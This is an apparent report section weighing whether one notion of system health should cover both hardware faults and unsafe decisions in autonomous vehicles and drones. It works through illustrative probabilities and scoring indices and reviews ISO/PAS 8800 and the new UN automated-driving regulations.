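A wrong model is more immediately dangerous in the planner because the planner's output is an action. In the climbing example, the plan assumes the motor warms by 20°C an hour. If friction got worse and the motor warmed by 30°C an hour, a two-hour drive would take it to 80°C. With a working temperature sensor, the planner would detect the faster rise and could stop early, using some of the spare hour. If the sensor were stuck at 40°C, the rover would keep climbing, and an emergency system that read the same sensor would not stop it.

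## Whether one notion of system health should cover both kinds of failure

System health usually means a system's ability to function as intended. Khan and Yairi would widen the term to cover decisions, because software now makes many decisions that people used to make, and those can also get worse or break a rule.

### Why a single notion is attractive

Goebel and colleagues cite a US survey in which equipment malfunction contributed to 6.8% of car crashes. Drivers' mistakes contributed to many of the others. When software drives the car, driving mistakes are failures of the system itself, so a health report limited to brakes and cameras would leave out much of the danger.

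Hardware faults can also cause bad decisions, so combining the two monitors' evidence can give a much better diagnosis than either monitor alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone's GPS receiver is faulty on 1% of flights:

| | Faulty receiver | Sound receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hardware monitor raises an alert | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that the decision monitor flags the route | 50% | 5% |

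The chance of a faulty receiver is 14% given only the hardware alert and 9% given only the flagged route. It rises to 62% given both, provided the two monitors' false alarms are independent. A mechanic might reasonably ignore either alert alone, but should check the receiver after seeing both.

The operator also needs a single answer about whether the machine may continue. If one screen shows sound hardware and another shows a doubtful route, the operator has to weigh the two, perhaps in seconds. Engineers could decide how to weigh them in advance, when others have time to check the decision.

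Health management has spread well beyond worn parts. Goebel and colleagues trace its growth from bearings and batteries to airspace safety and human health. They also describe "remaining secure life", an estimate of how long a system will stay secure as an attack spreads through it. Forecasting still applies in this case, even though an attack is not a form of wear.

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, extend the approach to AI in general. They divide an AI system into data, model, hardware, software and people, and define failure as any deviation from expected performance. In this framework, a model can age without any physical change. For example, a model that detects the mood of social media posts gets worse as slang changes.

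These arguments show that monitors should share evidence and that somebody should plan the response in advance. Neither requires treating hardware faults and unsafe decisions as the same kind of problem.

### Disputed rules

Engineers who disagree about a pump can measure its pressure and compare it with the specification, but people who disagree about an ethical rule may agree on every measurement. For instance, no sensor could settle a question that came up during work on new UN rules for automated driving, when experts considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to keep discussing it.

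Hardware limits also involve value judgments, such as how many false alarms to accept before aborting a rocket launch. But once engineers have chosen a pressure limit, they can test whether a pump meets it, whereas people who adopt a rule such as "treat people with respect" still disagree about whether it has been followed in each case.

Goebel and colleagues deal with the question "whose ethics?" partly by starting from the minimum standards set by law. They then suggest making ethics a top-level design requirement and breaking it down into safety, privacy, cybersecurity and sustainability, each with its own measures. Privacy measures include limits on how long an operator keeps data and who can see it.

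In the case of the wildfire drone, a monitor could check whether the operator had deleted footage of the evacuation camp on time, but not whether the drone should have filmed the camp at all. Goebel and colleagues doubt that AI systems will behave fully ethically soon and recommend measurable attributes as a better goal for now.

### Decisions that were bad from the start

A system has degraded only if it used to work better. Khan and Yairi cite research in which pedestrian detectors were up to 7.5% less accurate for people with darker skin in some conditions. If a new car has this problem on the day of delivery, the problem is not degradation, because nothing in the car has worn out.

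A monitor that learned what is normal from the machine's own history would miss unsafe decisions the machine had always made. The check for unusual choices in Khan and Yairi's ethics module therefore needs a profile of expected behavior that comes from an independent standard.

Hardware and decision-making can both be faulty from the start. A defective new chip departs from its design, but a biased detector may match its design and training exactly. Defining health as fitness for the conditions, as Borth and colleagues do, avoids this difficulty because it compares the detector with the required success rate instead of its original state.

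Built-in errors also make failure rates misleading. Mishra and colleagues propose measuring AI systems by the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. If a fleet of drones has four pump failures in 10,000 flight hours, the mean time between failures is 2,500 hours, which helps the operator decide how many spare pumps to buy.

Now suppose the same fleet also enters a no-fly zone four times, always at the same place, because its map omits that zone. The mean is again 2,500 hours, but the next drone that takes that route will almost certainly enter the zone, and drones elsewhere will not. The operator needs to correct the map but can't tell that from the mean.

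Mishra and colleagues apply their framework to status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. These data typically show outages and slowdowns, so a service that ran without interruption but gave harmful advice could have an excellent record.

### Different repairs and different people

A mechanic can replace a worn pump on one drone while the rest of the fleet keeps flying. A bad rule in the planner affects every drone that uses it. The designers have to change the rule, and a regulator may have to approve the change. A spare pump protects against a pump failure, but a second computer running the same planner would normally choose the same bad route.

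A symptom doesn't always show which repair is needed. For example, a bit flip in one drone's planner can cause a bad decision that looks like a design error, when reloading the software would fix the problem. This is a good reason to diagnose hardware faults and unsafe decisions together, but the diagnosis must still identify the right repair and the right person to handle it.

Calling an unsafe decision a "malfunction" can also obscure a human choice. Suppose a delivery company sets the penalty for entering closed airspace so low in its drones' software that they regularly take illegal shortcuts. The software is doing what the company chose, but a report that lists these flights as "poor decision health" makes them sound like an accident that happened to the company.

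Goebel and colleagues assign engineers a "duty of inquiry" to question requirements instead of assuming that someone else has settled the ethics. Engineers would find this duty easier to neglect if a label made every wrong look like a technical defect.

Mishra and colleagues' definition of failure has a similar weakness, because "expected performance" depends on whose expectations count. One of their examples is a set of deepfake images that spread on the social network X in January 2024, but the software that made them may have done exactly what its users wanted. Their table of measures for trustworthy AI, adapted from an OECD catalog, includes many for performance and fairness but none for accountability or human well-being.

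A health report could reduce this problem by naming the rule a machine broke and the organization that set it. Khan and Yairi's log is a partial solution because it stores the weights behind each decision.

### Testing a single index

Khan and Yairi suggest that a "mission integrity index" could combine the absence of critical failures with the absence of ethical violations. They note that no standard measure of this kind exists.

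Suppose that engineers score a drone's hardware and its decisions from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. These three drones have the same average, but Khan and Yairi's own table of responses would treat them differently, if a score of 0.5 triggers a critical alert and 0.7 a moderate one:

| Hardware | Decisions | Average | Minimum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Override the decision, for example by choosing another route |
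| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Return to base or make an emergency landing |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Reduce the payload or range and monitor more closely |

If system health is the average of a hardware score and a decision score, good hardware can make up for bad decisions. For example, a drone that scores 0.9 for hardware and 0.5 for decisions has an average of 0.7. If a mechanic raised its hardware score to 1.0, the average would rise to 0.75, although the drone would still be choosing the same bad route. Unequal weights don't solve the problem. With weights of 0.6 for hardware and 0.4 for decisions, the drone scores 0.74 before the repair, the same as a drone that scores 0.7 for hardware and 0.8 for decisions.

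The minimum is better because a high score can't cancel a low one. If both scores must be at least 0.6, the minimum also gives the correct yes or no for all three drones. However, it doesn't distinguish the first drone, which needs a new route, from the second, which needs to land. It also fails when the limits differ. If hardware must score at least 0.8 and decisions at least 0.6, a drone with 0.7 for hardware and 0.9 for decisions should stop, while one with 0.9 for hardware and 0.7 for decisions may continue, yet both have a minimum of 0.7.

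A report can score hardware health and decision safety separately and still give the operator one answer, such as "do not continue: route unacceptable, hardware sound", so the need for a single answer does not justify a single score.

Separate scores for hardware health and decision safety are not always enough. If the decision monitor relies on a GPS receiver that may be faulty, a decision score of 0.9 is unreliable. The system should report the decision score as "unknown" and identify the receiver as the reason. A combined index would include that 0.9 in a total that looks precise.

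If the hardware and decision scores are probabilities, combining them requires knowing how often hardware faults and bad decisions occur on the same flight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hardware lasts the flight and a 50% chance that every decision is acceptable. If the two are independent, the chance that both go well is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. If hardware faults cause bad decisions, the problems tend to occur on the same flights, and the chance can be as high as 50%. If the problems never occur on the same flight, it is 40%.

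An index works better for reviewing a fleet after its missions. Suppose that out of 1,000 missions, 20 had a critical hardware failure, 30 had an ethical violation and 5 of these had both. Then 45 missions had at least one problem and 95.5% had neither. An operator could track that percentage from year to year, but would still need the separate counts, because 30 failures and 20 violations would give the same result. The five missions with both problems should also be examined more closely, since a fault may have caused the violation.

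Khan and Yairi also propose measuring "mission success with integrity", which would count only completed missions, so a fleet could not score well by staying on the ground. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point about robots: refusing every task is not useful, but a high completion rate can hide rare, severe failures. The survey treats capability and safety as separate requirements that cannot substitute for each other. It proposes a single six-level scale, but the scale rates how well the evidence supports using a particular system in a particular setting, not the machine's condition at a given moment.

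### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in car standards

The main safety standards for cars separate hazards by cause. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems (functional safety). ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system is not good enough for the situation (safety of the intended functionality).

ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for what it calls functional insufficiencies. These examples show the division:

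| Problem | Main source of guidance |
|---|---|
| A failing chip corrupts the image from a camera | ISO 26262 |
| A bit flip damages the weights of a pedestrian detector | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A sound detector misses people who were rare in its training data | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers both random hardware errors and inadequate outputs in one framework but treats their causes separately. Manufacturers must justify the AI's safety with an assurance argument, a structured case that links claims to evidence. ISO explains that AI varies too much and changes too fast for one detailed set of requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk in every project.

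The specification also has a chapter on operation, whose topics include technical safety measures, data collection from cars in use, retraining and regular review of the assurance argument. Neither the published scope nor the list of contents includes a requirement to assess hardware and decisions together while the car is driving. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover one kind of failure, so neither is an obvious place for such a requirement. All three documents concern safety, so they don't cover an unfair or intrusive decision that endangers nobody.

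This framework is already changing. ISO lists the 2024 specification as due for revision, and on October 7, 2026 it registered a project for a full international standard, described in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). The old scope lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", while the new one refers only to "AI errors". It is too early in the project to tell whether this is a small step toward a single notion of system health or just a shorter description.

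### The new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the same rules for automated driving under two international agreements. One version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries such as the United States will consider adopting all or part of it.

The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, is the draft still open to objections. According to the United Nations, more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement would have to object to block it. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* lists 62 members, so at least 13 would have to object. The members that voted in June were unanimous, and officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

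The UN rules on automated driving go beyond the ISO documents by including traffic law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an automated car must avoid collisions, comply with traffic laws and have a safe fallback. The manufacturer must show in a single safety case that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

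The draft's requirements are mostly qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so engineers who wanted a decision score would have to choose their own scale and threshold.

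The rules connect faults with driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment on how a driving feature responds to failures, for example by using backup parts or switching off some functions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a guidance document, dated November 13, that covers driving in normal, critical and failure situations.

The published summaries do not describe any requirement to assess hardware and decisions together at run time. The two are assessed together mainly in the safety case before approval and in the monitoring of cars in service. For example, a manufacturer might have to show that a car with a failing camera will still stop at red lights. It could use one monitor that tracks both the camera and the car's decisions, or two separate monitors and a tested fallback. Either could be acceptable if the evidence showed that the car would stop.
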